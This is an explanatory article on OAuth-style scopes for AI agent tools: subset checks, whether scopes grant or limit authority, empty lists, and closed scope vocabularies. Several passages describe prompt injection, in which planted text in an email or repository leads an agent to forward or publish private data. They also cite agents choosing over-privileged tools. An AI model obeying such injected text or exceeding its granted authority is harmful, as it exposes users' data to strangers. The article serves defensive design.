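# Least-privilege scopes for AI agent tools: closed vocabularies, subset checks and borrowed permissions

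## What is a scope, and what does it do when an AI agent calls a tool?

A scope is a named permission, such as "read mail" or "write to the calendar". The term comes from OAuth 2.0, a 2012 web security standard that lets people give an application access to part of an account instead of all of it. Developers now also use scopes for AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses what to do next. Each tool lists the scopes it requires, and before a call runs, ordinary code compares that list with the scopes the agent holds.

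The aim is to keep an agent's authority close to what its task needs. This aim is fifty years old in computer security, but it is harder to achieve with agents than with conventional programs.

### Agents, tools and calls

A large language model on its own produces only text. It becomes an agent when a surrounding program gives it an objective, tools and the credentials those tools need, and carries out the actions the model picks. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) defines agents roughly this way. It uses the term "planner" for the component that breaks a task into steps and selects the tool calls. The planner is typically a language model running in a loop.

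A tool is usually something ordinary, such as a database query, a file operation or a request to a web service. The model receives a description of each tool and the arguments it takes. It uses a tool by writing a structured request, known as a tool call, with the tool's name and arguments. The surrounding program executes the request and adds the result to the text that the model reads before it chooses its next step. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) define tool calls broadly to include both reading and deleting a file, because both need authorization even though their consequences differ. They cite a count of 177,436 agent tools in public repositories, all created between November 2024 and February 2026, with a rising share that act on something.

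So the model never accesses the mailbox directly. It writes a request as text, and conventional software runs the scope checks and can refuse the request whatever the model wrote.

### Access tokens and the four parties in OAuth

Before OAuth, a person who wanted an outside application to work with her data typically gave it her password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists several problems with this. The application has to store the password, usually in clear text, and gets far broader access than it needs. The owner cannot revoke one application's access without changing the password, which locks out all the others too. A break-in at any one of them exposes the password and all the data it protects.

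OAuth replaces the password with an access token, a string that stands for a particular set of scopes and a particular lifetime. The application presents the token with its requests. Hardt's example is a woman who wants a printing service to print photos that she keeps on a photo-sharing site. She is the user (the standard's term is "resource owner"). The printing service is the client, which here always means software, not a customer. The photo site is the resource server because it holds the photos. An authorization server, which the photo site trusts, issues the tokens.

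The printing service asks the user for authorization, preferably by sending her to the authorization server. She logs in and approves the request there, so the printing service never sees her password. The printing service then exchanges the proof of her approval for an access token and sends the token to the photo site, which validates it and returns the photos.

In this exchange, scopes are a list of case-sensitive strings separated by spaces. Their order doesn't matter, and each string adds a further range of access. Hardt leaves the choice of strings to the authorization server, so OAuth defines how to write a list of scopes but not what "mail.read" covers. The authorization server may also issue fewer scopes than the client requested, but it must then send the client a list of the scopes it issued. The scopes an agent holds can therefore differ from those it requested, and only the ones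 it holds matter when it calls a tool.

Auth0's *Permissions, Privileges, and Scopes* explains scopes with a hotel example. A stranger tells the concierge that a guest has sent him to fetch a briefcase from the guest's room. The concierge phones the guest to confirm, then goes upstairs with the stranger and makes sure he takes only the briefcase. The scope is fetching the briefcase. The stranger can do no more in the room than the guest could, but it depends on the system whether every scope only limits authority in this way or some scopes grant it.

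### Where the Model Context Protocol puts the agent

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) standardises how agents discover and call tools, and Parkinson and colleagues cite a study that found tens of thousands of MCP servers. The MCP documentation divides the software into hosts, clients and servers. The host is the application that coordinates everything, enforces consent requirements and handles the user's authorization decisions. It runs one or more clients, which communicate with the servers that offer the tools.

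The authorization specification of the Model Context Protocol maps these pieces onto OAuth:

| Party in OAuth | In the photo example | In MCP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User (resource owner) | The woman with the photos | The person for whom the agent works |
| Client | The printing service | The MCP client, inside the host |
| Authorization server | The server where she logs in and approves | A separate server, or one hosted together with the tool server |
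| Resource server | The photo-sharing site | The MCP server that offers the tools |

The table has no row for the language model, whose calls go through the client and use the client's token. This would hardly matter for a printing service, because a programmer decided in advance which requests the service would make. But an agent's token covers whatever requests the model chooses to make.

An MCP client that uses OAuth must send its token with every request, and the server must verify that the token was issued for that server. The revision that the Model Context Protocol (2026) scheduled for July 28 also makes the protocol stateless, so each request has to carry everything the server needs to handle it. If a token is valid but lacks the required scopes, the server should refuse the request with the error "insufficient_scope" and list the scopes that the operation needs.

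The specification allows authorization to vary between deployments in three ways. Authorization is optional, so a server can conform to MCP without checking any scopes. Tool servers that communicate with the host over standard input and output, as is common on a single machine, should get their credentials from the local environment instead of following the OAuth procedure. A server that does check scopes may determine which ones are required from the arguments of each request. In the simpler example below, every tool has a fixed list of required scopes.

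### Least privilege, and why agents strain it

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists eight design principles for protection mechanisms, three of which apply directly to scopes.

Least privilege is the rule that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". It limits the damage from an accident or an error, and it leaves fewer programs to examine when someone misuses a privilege.

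Under fail-safe defaults, a system refuses access unless a rule permits it. Saltzer and Schroeder favor this approach because a mistake in a mechanism that grants permission tends to lock out an entitled user, who complains, while a mistake in a list of exclusions tends to let in someone who should be kept out, and may go unnoticed.

Complete mediation requires the system to check every access to every object. Reusing the result of an earlier check to save time is risky, because the authority may have changed since then.

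A scope check on each tool call is meant to apply all three principles. The agent starts with no scopes, gains only those it is given, and is checked again at every call. Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles more as warnings than as absolute rules, and least privilege in particular has often not been followed, even in systems without agents. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis, which found that identities in cloud systems used 1% of their permissions, and a study which found that 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub, the code-hosting site, had more privileges than they needed.

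Least privilege is harder to apply to agents because the job is often unknown when somebody has to choose the privileges. A payroll program does the same thing every month, but a general-purpose agent receives its task in plain language, selects its tools while it runs, and may discover halfway through that it needs another one. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask industry how to establish least privilege for an agent whose required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed".

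Parkinson and colleagues illustrate this with a coding assistant connected to GitHub. If the user gives it an older type of token with the scope "repo", the assistant has roughly 40 tools at its disposal, including 16 that make changes, and they work on all the repositories open to that user. To summarise the open issues of one repository, it needs only two read-only tools in that repository. But a token limited to those tools would be too narrow for a later task such as repairing a broken build, which requires writing code. The assistant could ask the user to approve each extension as a compromise, but the vendor of one coding agent reports that its users approved 93% of such prompts. This suggests that prompts seldom stop anything, though the figure alone doesn't show how many approvals were careless and how many were justified.

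Models also do not reliably limit themselves to the privileges they need. In a test with 544 scenarios, which Parkinson and colleagues also cite, 6 of 11 agents picked an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of cases, even though a less privileged one would have been enough.

The other problem is that text can redirect an agent. A language model reads its user's instructions and the contents of a web page or an email as one stream of text, so a sentence planted in the email can change what the model does next. Surapani and colleagues give the inbox as a clear example, because the agent needs authority to read it and strangers can leave instructions there. Parkinson and colleagues recount a reported attack on an agent with the broad kind of GitHub access just described. A malicious instruction in a public repository led the agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them. They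 judge that a token restricted to reading a single repository would have prevented the attack. Excess authority in a payroll program mostly goes unused, but in an agent it is available to anyone who can get text in front of the model.

### An office assistant with six scopes and four tools

Managing calendars is among the everyday uses that Booth and colleagues list for agents in companies, and a small invented assistant of that sort can carry the rest of the discussion. Its vocabulary, meaning the complete list of valid scope names, has six entries: mail.read, mail.send, calendar.read, calendar.write, files.read and files.delete. The assistant can see four tools. It holds three scopes:

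G = {mail.read, calendar.read, calendar.write}

The granted set, G, contains the scopes an agent holds when it calls a tool. The required set, R, contains the scopes the tool declares that its caller must hold. A call passes the scope check if every scope in R is also in G.

| Tool | What it does | Required set R | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| list_messages | Lists the messages in the inbox | mail.read | Passes |
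| send_message | Sends an email | mail.send | Refused: mail.send is missing |
| book_from_email | Reads an email and enters the meeting it proposes in the calendar | mail.read, calendar.write | Passes |
| delete_file | Deletes a file | files.delete | Refused: files.delete is missing |

None of the four tools requires calendar.read, so the assistant holds one scope it cannot use here. Strictly applying least privilege would mean removing it. Somebody probably granted it because an assistant that keeps a calendar will eventually need to read one, and unneeded permissions usually accumulate this way.

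Suppose the user types: "Put the meeting from Dana's email in my calendar." One call then passes through these stages.

1. Proposal. The model reads the request and the tool descriptions, and writes a call to book_from_email with the identifier of Dana's message as its argument. Nothing has happened yet outside the model.
2. Dispatch. The host picks up the call, and its MCP client sends it to the tool server together with the access token.
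3. Token validation. The server verifies that the token is current and that the authorization server issued it for this server. An expired or foreign token ends the matter here.
4. Scope check. The server looks up R for book_from_email and compares it with G. The assistant holds both mail.read and calendar.write, so the call goes on.
5. Policy engine. This is a program that decides a single call from written rules, and it can take into account the caller, the action, the resource, the arguments and the circumstances. One rule might allow the assistant to add meetings to its user's own calendar and to nobody else's.
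6. Execution. The tool opens Dana's message and writes the meeting into the calendar. The mail and calendar systems behind the tool may apply access controls of their own.
7. Return. The result goes back through the client to the host and joins the text that the model reads before its next proposal.

Other systems check scopes elsewhere, such as in the host or in a gateway that all calls pass through. The general name for the code that allows or blocks a call is the policy enforcement point. Surapani and colleagues treat it as the boundary between what a model proposes and what happens in the world.

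Suppose Dana's message also contains a line telling the assistant to forward the whole inbox to an outside address. The model may follow this instruction and propose a call to send_message. At stage 4, the server finds that mail.send is in R but not in G, so it refuses the call and never passes it to the policy engine. This works even if nobody recognises the line as an attack, because the server compares two short lists of names without reading Dana's email.

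## Does a scope grant permission, or only limit it?

The office assistant holds calendar.write, so its call to book_from_email passes the scope check. The check doesn't test whether the user herself may write to that calendar. In some systems her permissions still matter, because a scope only limits authority that the user already has. In others, the scope grants the authority regardless of her permissions.

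To compare the two, scopes and user permissions need a common unit. The single operation will do, such as adding an entry to a particular calendar. Let P be the set of operations that the user may perform. Let F(G) be the footprint of the granted set, meaning every operation that its scopes let their holder perform if nothing else stands in the way. The agent's effective authority, E, is then:

- Scope as restriction: E = P ∩ F(G)
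- Scope as grant: E = F(G)

Suppose the user is a temporary worker who can read but not change her department's calendar, and can read and send her own mail. The assistant holds the same three scopes as before.

| Operation | May the user do it? | Does a scope in G cover it? | Restriction | Grant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read her mail | Yes | Yes | Allowed | Allowed |
| Read the calendar | Yes | Yes | Allowed | Allowed |
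| Write to the calendar | No | Yes | Refused | Allowed |
| Send mail | Yes | No | Refused | Refused |

The outcomes differ only for operations in F(G) but not in P, which here means writing to the calendar. If F(G) ⊆ P, both formulas give the same answer for every call, so a developer who tests with an administrator's account may never find out which one she has built.

The subset check gives the same result whether a scope grants permission or only limits it. If scopes grant permission, a call that passes the check is allowed unless a policy rule stops it. If scopes only limit permission, a later component must also look up what the user may do. In the seven stages above, that would be the policy engine or the calendar system itself. If neither does so, the scope works as a grant, even if the designers intended it only as a limit.

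### Bertocci's case for restriction

Vittorio Bertocci argued in Auth0's *On The Nature of OAuth2’s Scopes* (2018) that scopes only limit permission. In his view, scopes belong to delegation, where an application acts for a user, and can never let the application do more than the user could.

Bertocci starts with OAuth's original purpose, which was to let an application such as LinkedIn request a person's Gmail contacts and nothing else. He expects the reply that an original purpose doesn't rule out other uses, so he adds a test that anyone can repeat.

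A web application obtains a token with the scope Mail.Read for user A and requests "my messages". The mail service returns them, and does so again when the application puts A's identifier in the address. When the application puts user B's identifier there instead, the service returns an error, although the token still carries Mail.Read. The scope specifies a kind of resource, mail, but not a particular inbox. To decide whether to allow the request, the service needs the scope, the user's identity (which the token carries separately) and the inbox named in the request.

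One could try to repair this by naming the individual resource in the scope, for instance with a document's identifier followed by ":read". Then the presence of the scope would be enough to open the document. Bertocci accepts that this is technically possible and lists what it costs:

- The authorization server must know every document and everyone's rights to it, and must hear of each change in time.
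- Applications must request a token per document, in repositories that can hold millions of them. Even a program that makes thumbnails for a folder would cause a surge of requests.
- Putting many permissions into one token to avoid this can make the token unmanageably large.

Unix and Windows, he points out, don't attempt it. They keep the access rules with each file and evaluate them when someone opens it.

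He also worries that developers who learn that a scope is sufficient will skip the further check when they receive an ordinary delegated scope, and will hand over an inbox without confirming whose it is.

The mailbox test is convincing for delegated access. Bertocci's practical objections apply only to scopes that name individual resources. A scope that gives access to every mailbox in a company is broad enough to avoid them. It requires no knowledge of individual mailboxes and fits into a few characters. Bertocci also calls the meaning of "scope" a matter of agreement and says readers are formally free to use the word differently.

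### Programs that act for nobody in particular

A program that backs up a company's mail every night runs with no user signed in, so P is empty. If scopes only restrict, then E = ∅ ∩ F(G) = ∅, and the program can't copy anything, however many scopes it holds. Intersecting limits never produces authority, so at least one of the sets has to confer some. A person's permissions do this when an application acts for her, but between two machines there is no such person, so the scope itself has to confer the authority.

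This is the strongest argument that a scope grants permission, and OAuth supports this kind of access. In its client credentials flow, a program authenticates as itself and receives a token without any user taking part. Microsoft describes these permissions as granted directly to the client application, for background services and other programs that nobody operates interactively. It recommends access without a user for automation, backup, and cases where the data can't be confined to a single user.

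The restriction formula works again if the program has its own account, whose permissions replace P. Microsoft offers something like this for autonomous agents, which can optionally sign in through a user account made for the agent when a resource requires a user identity. An administrator must still give that account its permissions, so this moves the grant from the scope to the account.

Bertocci's own solution puts such authority outside the scopes. *JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Bertocci, 2021), published by the internet standards body IETF, defines a common format for tokens. It has a section on authorization outside delegation and registers roles, groups and entitlements as separate fields. On this view, the backup program gets its authority from a role, and "scope" keeps a single meaning. The remaining dispute is largely about naming, but using one name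 for both cases can mislead the person approving a scope.

### One name for two permissions

Microsoft Graph is the interface through which programs reach mail, files and calendars in Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft divides its permissions into delegated permissions, which it also calls scopes, and application permissions, which it also calls app roles. Many names exist in both forms. Microsoft lists these two under Mail.Read:

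| | Delegated Mail.Read | Application Mail.Read |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the program can read | The signed-in user's mailbox | All mailboxes in the organization |
| Signed-in user | Required | None |
| Who can consent | The user, unless the organization forbids it, or an administrator | Only an administrator |
| Start of the identifier | 570282fd | 810c84a8 |

Software can tell the two apart by their identifiers. A person who reads only "Mail.Read" in a configuration file or a project plan can't.

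The rest of the naming scheme doesn't resolve the ambiguity. Names in Microsoft Graph consist of a resource, an operation and sometimes a constraint such as "All". In Microsoft's example, an application with the delegated permission Files.Read.All acts on behalf of a user called Tom and can read every file that he owns, that someone has shared with him or that he can access through a role. With the application permission of the same name, it can read every file in the organization. Microsoft explains that a name without a constraint is limited by default to the signed-in user's data, but the application permission Mail.Read has no constraint in its name and gives access to every mailbox.

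Testing with an administrator's account can also hide the difference between delegated and application permissions. Microsoft's *Configure permission for an application* describes a program that can update user profiles. With a delegated permission, the program can change every profile in the organization if the signed-in user is an application administrator, but only the user's own profile if she doesn't have that role. With the application permission User.ReadWrite.All, it can change every profile, whoever started it.

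Administrators can narrow application permissions after granting them. For Mail.Read, Microsoft lets them add an access policy that confines a program to specific mailboxes. The restriction is separate from the broad grant, so somebody has to remember to add it.

### When an agent moves to its own credentials

Microsoft distinguishes attended AI agents, which act on a user's behalf, from unattended ones, which act on their own authority. For an attended agent, the user signs in to an application, which passes her token to Microsoft's Agent Service. The service exchanges it for a token that carries both the agent's identity and the user's delegated permissions. The agent can then reach only what the user has consented to and is allowed to use herself. An unattended agent uses the client credentials flow.

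Suppose a company of 400 people starts with an attended office assistant. Each employee signs in, and the assistant reads that employee's mail. Later the company wants meetings to appear in calendars overnight, when nobody is signed in, so a developer switches the assistant to its own credentials with the application permission Mail.Read. The assistant can now read all 400 mailboxes on every run, and an administrator's approval has replaced each employee's consent. The scope check still passes, because list_messages still requires mail.read and the assistant still holds it.

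The switch also extends the reach of anyone who can influence the agent. An instruction hidden in Dana's email could previously reach one person's messages through list_messages. After the switch it could reach everyone's, unless another control stops it. *Agentic AI Architecture and Identity Implications using Microsoft Entra*, from the consultancy WWT, considers an agent's own token reasonable for a batch job with no human involved, but much worse once people type requests into a chat window, because nobody limited the token to what the person asking may see. Even an employee who asks an innocent question could get an answer drawn from the managing director's mail. The agent is then a confused deputy, a program with legitimate authority that is led to use it for someone who lacks it.

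To determine which rule applies to a call, one has to look at the token behind it, because knowing which agent made the call isn't enough. Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) found that agent identities in Entra, Microsoft's identity service, can receive both delegated grants and application permissions, as well as group memberships and administrative roles. Microsoft limits the damage somewhat by blocking certain high-risk Graph permissions for agent identities and rejecting any request that includes one.

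### What GitHub and AWS write

GitHub's *Scopes for OAuth apps* states that scopes limit access for tokens and "do not grant any additional permission beyond that which the user already has". But most entries in a table further down the page begin with "Grants". The "repo" scope, for example, "Grants full access to public and private repositories".

Both statements can be true, because they use different baselines. A token with "repo" can do much more than a token with no scopes, but nothing that the user couldn't already do. The delete_repo entry includes this limit, since it covers only repositories that the user administers. A reader who goes straight to the table could easily take the other entries to grant access regardless of the user's own permissions.

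GitHub Apps, a newer kind of integration, use fine-grained permissions instead of scopes, and each of the two formulas applies to a different kind of token. A user access token has only the permissions that the user and the app share. If the app may write to a repository but the user may only read it, the token can only read it. Likewise, if the app has access to repositories A and B and the user has access to B and C, the token can access only B. For an installation access token, which doesn't represent a user, GitHub considers only the app's permissions. An agent that swaps a user token for an installation token therefore undergoes the same change as the office assistant above.

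In Amazon Web Services (AWS), an administrator can attach a permissions boundary to a user or a role. AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities* explains that the boundary "limits the user's permissions but does not provide permissions on its own". In its example, a user called Shirley Rodriguez has a boundary that allows storage, monitoring and virtual machines, but her only other policy allows her to create user accounts. The two don't overlap, so she can do nothing in AWS until someone changes one of them. The backup program had the same empty intersection. AWS's *Understanding permissions* says that session policies, which apply to a temporary session, also limit the underlying user without granting any additional access. The same pattern applies when an agent's policy can only narrow the owner's policy.

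The boundary is not a complete cap, however. AWS also has policies attached to a resource, such as a stored password, that name the users who may access it. If such a policy grants access directly to a user in the same account, the boundary doesn't block it merely by leaving the operation out. Let I be what the user's own policies allow, B the boundary, D the direct grants from resources and X everything that some policy explicitly denies. Leaving aside the other policy types, the rule for such a user is:

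E = ((I ∩ B) ∪ D) \ X

AWS illustrates this with a user called Nikhil. His boundary doesn't mention the service that stores secrets, but he can still read a secret if the secret's own policy allows it. He can't write to a storage area for logs, even if its policy allows it, because his boundary explicitly denies that. Anyone who treats the boundary as a plain intersection would wrongly conclude that he can't read the secret.

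### Missing and empty lists

If scopes grant permission, an agent with no scopes has no authority, since F(∅) = ∅. If scopes only limit permission, applying the restriction formula literally gives the same result, because P ∩ ∅ = ∅. But many designers of restrictions take an empty list to mean that there are no limits. They skip the intersection, and E becomes all of P, or everything the agent could otherwise do.

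Crabtalk's *0082* (2026) is a design of this sort, for software that runs AI agents. Each agent has lists of the tools, skills and MCP servers it may use, and a list of "members", the other agents to which it may delegate work. An empty list of tools, skills or servers means no restriction, but according to a comment in the code, an empty list of members means no delegation. The default agent has four empty lists, and the design describes it as having no scope restrictions, which contradicts the comment unless the default agent is an exception.

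Suppose an operator gives a sub-agent one MCP server, called "search", and leaves its other lists empty. The sub-agent can use only that server. The operator later deletes the entry to stop the sub-agent from using any server. But an empty list sets no limit, so the sub-agent can now use every server. It also loses its limits on tools, because the software builds a list of permitted tools only when at least one of the lists of skills, servers and members has an entry.

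Crabtalk enforces its lists in ordinary code. Its designers chose lists of permitted items over lists of forbidden ones so that an agent can't use a new tool until someone grants it. This protection applies only to agents whose list has at least one entry. Even a restricted agent always keeps "bash", which runs arbitrary commands on the machine, although one reason the designers give for having scopes is that a research agent doesn't need bash.

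GitHub handles a missing list in two other ways. GitHub says an OAuth token without scopes gets read-only access to public information. A program requesting an installation token can list the permissions it wants, but if it doesn't, the token receives every permission the app has, according to a copy of GitHub's interface description published by AprovanLabs. This default is less dangerous than having no limit, because the token can't exceed the app's permissions, but forgetting the parameter still produces the broadest token available.

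Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults favours refusing access in all these cases. A system can also refuse to proceed without a list. In another AWS example, an administrator called María lets a colleague, Zhang, create user accounts only if each has a particular permissions boundary. Zhang forgets the boundary, and AWS rejects the new account. If María had relied only on her written instructions, AWS would have created the account without one.

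### Intersecting approval, consent and request

The Agent Trust Handshake Protocol, a proposal for authorizing agents, leaves less room for one party to grant too much. ATH Protocol intersects three lists of scopes before it issues a token:

effective scopes = approved ∩ consented ∩ requested

The operator of the service approves scopes for the agent, the user consents to scopes, and the agent requests scopes for a particular use. In the protocol's example, the operator has approved mail:read and mail:send, and the user has consented to both of those and to mail:delete. The agent requests and receives only mail:read. It couldn't have obtained mail:delete by asking, because the operator never approved it. The response must also break down the sets so the agent's developer can see why a scope is missing.

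The protocol contrasts this with an agent that gets everything its user consents to. That comparison slightly overstates the protocol's advantage, because an ordinary OAuth authorization server may already issue fewer scopes than the client requested. The protocol improves on this by making the operator's approval a required part of the calculation.

All three sets contain scope names, not the user's actual permissions. The temporary worker could consent to calendar.write without being able to write to the calendar herself. If the operator has approved that scope and the assistant requests it, it will be in G. The formula therefore determines G but not how the service uses it. To guarantee that the assistant never exceeds its user's permissions, the service must still compute P ∩ F(G). The formula also doesn't suit an agent that runs at night without a user, because the set of consented scopes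 is then empty, and so is G. Someone else's approval would have to replace the user's consent.

### How to tell which reading a system uses

Documentation can mislead, as the word "Grants" on GitHub's page shows, but a few calls will show whether a scope grants permission or only limits it. The test requires a harmless operation, such as adding an entry to a test calendar, and two users, only one of whom is allowed to perform it.

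1. Call the tool for the user who may write, with calendar.write in G. The call should succeed. If it fails, something else is wrong and the later steps would prove nothing.
2. Repeat the call without calendar.write, leaving another scope in G so that the list isn't empty. If it still succeeds, the system isn't enforcing this scope at all.
3. Restore calendar.write and call the tool for the user who may not write. A refusal means that the system treats the scope as a restriction. If the entry appears in the calendar, the scope is a grant.
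4. Remove every scope and call the tool again for the user who may write. If the call succeeds, the system takes an empty list to mean "no limits".
5. If the agent can also run on its own credentials, restore the scope and call the tool with no user signed in, once for each user's calendar. Any entry that appears shows that the agent has authority of its own, and the calendars it can change show how far that authority extends.

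## Why use a fixed list of scope names, and which typing errors does it catch?

To the software, a scope name such as calendar.write is just a string, so a scope check only works if the same string appears in the tool's required set, the agent's granted set and every rule that mentions the scope. The subset check treats a misspelt name like a missing permission.

A system with a closed vocabulary has a fixed, published list of scope names and rejects any other name with an error, while one with an open vocabulary accepts any string. If the office assistant's vocabulary were open, its six names would only be a convention, and the system would accept a typo such as "mail.snd".

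A fixed list of scope names is useful mainly because some typos would otherwise remove a protection without anybody noticing. It also shows administrators which permissions exist.

### What four typos do

Suppose the company decides to let the assistant send mail. An administrator adds mail.send to G and sets up two safeguards. A deny rule in the policy engine blocks any call that requires mail.send if the recipient is outside the company. The host also has an approval list, and asks the user before it runs a tool whose required set contains a scope on that list. If the system accepts free strings, a single typo has these effects:

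| Typo | What happens | Fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "mail.raed" in the grant | G lacks mail.read, so the server refuses list_messages | Closed |
| "mail.snd" in the required set of send_message | No agent holds mail.snd, so the server refuses every call to send_message | Closed |
| "mail.snd" in the deny rule | The rule never matches, so the assistant can write to outsiders | Open |
| "mail.snd" in the approval list | send_message requires mail.send, which isn't on the list, so the host doesn't ask the user | Open |

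A system fails closed if it refuses the call when something is wrong, and fails open if it lets the call through.

Users will soon report the first two typos, because the assistant can't read mail or can't send it. The other two cause no visible trouble. The assistant still sends mail as it should, and the company may not discover the broken rule until a confidential message has reached an outsider. Saltzer and Schroeder preferred lists of permissions to lists of exclusions for much the same reason.

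A typo that fails closed can also stay hidden if it affects something people rarely use. The blog One Cloud Please gives the example of a login rule that admits people from the primary site or an emergency account from anywhere, but misspells the attribute that marks the emergency account. Ordinary logins still succeed because they come from the primary site. The typo shows up when that site is unavailable and the emergency account can't get in.

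### When a misspelt requirement lets a caller in

The table assumes that no agent can obtain mail.snd. The equivalent assumption is false on Android, because apps can define their own permissions. Android Developers' *Custom Permission Typos* describes an app whose developer meant to protect a component with READ_CONTACTS but typed READ_CONACTS. No app has defined the misspelt permission, so a malicious app can define it and gain access to the component.

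The office assistant could have a similar problem without any attacker. The MCP server's "insufficient_scope" error would list mail.snd, the client could request a new token that includes it, and an authorization server that accepts any string as a scope might issue one. The send_message tool would then work, but the deny rule and the approval list would not apply to it, because both contain the correctly spelt mail.send, which the tool no longer requires.

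Some software deletes unknown names from a list instead of rejecting the list. In a grant, the only harm is that the agent loses a permission, but in a required set the deletion is dangerous because it removes a requirement. Deleting mail.snd from {mail.snd} leaves R = ∅, which is a subset of every set, so every agent passes the scope check, even one with no scopes. Deleting "calendar.wirte" from the required set of book_from_email leaves only mail.read, so any agent that may read mail can use the tool to write to the calendar. Ignoring an unknown name is therefore safe only in a list where each extra name adds authority.

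### Four chances to reject an unknown name

Let V be the vocabulary. Any list of scope names, L, has to satisfy L ⊆ V. If it doesn't, the software reports the names in L \ V and stops. Developers can apply this test at four moments:

1. Compilation. Some programming languages have a type for "one of these six strings". A compiler then rejects "mail.snd" in the source code, and most editors underline it as soon as somebody types it. But the compiler doesn't check configuration files, databases or requests from outside.
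2. Registration of a tool. When the server loads send_message, it compares the tool's required set with V and refuses to offer the tool if a name is unknown. This works even if another team wrote the tool in another language.
3. Writing a grant. The administration software refuses to save "mail.raed" while the administrator is still at the screen. It should apply the same test to deny rules and approval lists, where typos fail open.
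4. Request for a token. The authorization server returns an error to a client that requests "mail.raed". This is the last chance to catch the mistake before a call, and the person who made it may be long gone.

Together, these tests raise an error for each of the four typos in the table before the assistant makes any calls. They take almost no time to run because each only looks up a few strings in a short list.

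### Nine scopes in a single file

*Stopping AI agent tool calls with deny-by-default*, by the developer kanta13jp1, describes a small system with a closed vocabulary of scopes. At Jibun K.K., AI agents act as six departments, including finance, marketing and legal, and call tools that can send messages or make purchases. One TypeScript file lists all the scopes: read, suggest, create, update, delete, send, purchase, discount and external_share. kanta13jp1 argues that if scopes were free strings, every new server function would introduce its own, and least privilege would break down across the company.

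A second list in the file contains the five scopes that need the chief executive's approval: delete, send, purchase, discount and external_share. If the entries were plain strings, a typo such as "purchse" would normally let purchases go ahead without approval. The code declares them as members of the scope type, so a compiler can reject the typo.

The file also assigns default scopes to each role. The finance agent can read, suggest, create and update, but not purchase. Role names, unlike scopes, are plain strings. An agent with an unknown role gets only read and suggest, so misspelling a role generally reduces the agent's permissions.

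Before a tool call runs, the server checks that the role allows all the requested scopes. It refuses an empty list, which would otherwise pass because the empty set is a subset of every set. It gives a different reason for each kind of refusal, so a developer can tell an empty list from a missing scope or a missing approval.

Two mistakes still got through during development. The chief executive's agent had the scope list ["all"], but "all" wasn't one of the nine names. A clean-up function silently removed it, so the agent couldn't call any tools until kanta13jp1 added a special case. An error message would have shown the cause.

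The other mistake failed open. The server let older chat clients skip the scope check because they never declared scopes, and it recognised them by the absence of certain fields in the request. A coding agent, Codex, sent its list in a field called "scopes", which the code didn't look for, so its calls bypassed the check for a few hours. The closed vocabulary couldn't catch this error because it covered the scope names but not the name of the field that held them. The server now recognises several spellings of the field. Refusing any request with an unknown field would be safer, though the exception for older clients would still let through a request that declares no scopes.

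### How standards and products treat unknown names

An OAuth authorization server can drop an unknown scope name, since it may issue fewer scopes than the client requested. It can also reject the request with the error "invalid_scope", which Hardt provides for a scope that is invalid, unknown or malformed. A client that requests "mail.raed calendar.read" may get a token for calendar.read or no token. If it gets the token and doesn't read the returned list of scopes, the typo goes unnoticed until a call fails.

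Implementers disagree about whether a server should ignore invalid scopes or return an error. In FHIR Chat's *Should Inferno fail servers ignoring invalid scopes* (2021), people who test health-data servers debated the question, quoting both passages of the standard. The OpenID discussion *Should AS entirely ignore the scopes in OpenID4VCI and 4VP* concerns a draft that required servers to ignore scopes they didn't recognize. One participant objected that OAuth leaves this choice to the server, and another proposed making the error mandatory instead. In *Using Keycloak with 1EdTech*, Sjovatsen, a user of the login software Keycloak, reports that a certification scheme required servers to skip invalid scopes and issue a token for the valid ones, but to return an error if the client sent no scopes at all.

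If a server ignores scope names it doesn't recognize, a client can request everything it might use and still work with an older server that lacks some of the scopes. But a typo then looks the same as an unsupported feature. In token requests this is mostly an inconvenience, because a dropped name leaves the client with less authority.

A newer OAuth standard, *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell), takes the strict approach. It defines structured requests for permissions too specific for an ordinary scope, such as transferring 45 euros to a particular merchant. Each request has a type, which determines the fields it may contain. The server must refuse any request with an unknown type, unknown fields, invalid values or missing required fields.

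Strictness matters more here because a field can limit authority. Suppose an optional field sets the maximum for a payment, and a client misspells the field's name. A server that ignored unknown fields would approve a payment with no maximum. Rejecting the whole request avoids this.

Lodderstedt and colleagues also warn about characters that look identical but have different codes, so a developer can type a name that looks right but doesn't match. They suggest using only ASCII characters, publishing a machine-readable list of types, or telling developers to copy names from the documentation.

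Connect2id's authorization server can filter scopes silently. According to the company's *How to define and manage OAuth 2.0 scopes*, an administrator can register a list of scopes for each client. In the usual flows where a user signs in, the server removes any scope not on the list from the client's request before it asks for consent, so the user never sees a misspelt name. If the administrator registers no list, the server filters nothing, and every requested string appears in the consent prompt.

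In Cedar, a language for writing authorization rules, the same typo can wrongly block a call or wrongly allow one, depending on the type of policy. Cedar denies a request unless a permit policy allows it, and a single matching forbid policy overrides every permit. It skips any policy that causes an error. A permit policy with a misspelt action therefore fails closed, but a forbid policy with the same typo never matches, so the call goes through if some permit policy covers it. Cedar's documentation calls it frustrating when a policy doesn't behave as expected, which is fair for a permit policy but understates the danger of a forbid policy that never matches.

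Developers can catch such errors by writing a schema that lists the valid actions and the types of users and resources. A validator compares each policy with the schema and reports "viewFiel", for example, as an unrecognised action. In an example from Common Fate, a policy uses a nonexistent action, "Invalid". The validator reports the unknown name and also reports that the policy is impossible, because it evaluates to false for every valid request.

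Applications can validate Cedar policies in a separate step when they create or load them. Cedar doesn't run the validator when it evaluates a request, and developers can use Cedar without a schema. A company that uses Cedar therefore has a closed vocabulary only if it writes the schema and runs the validator on every policy.

### How common are these errors?

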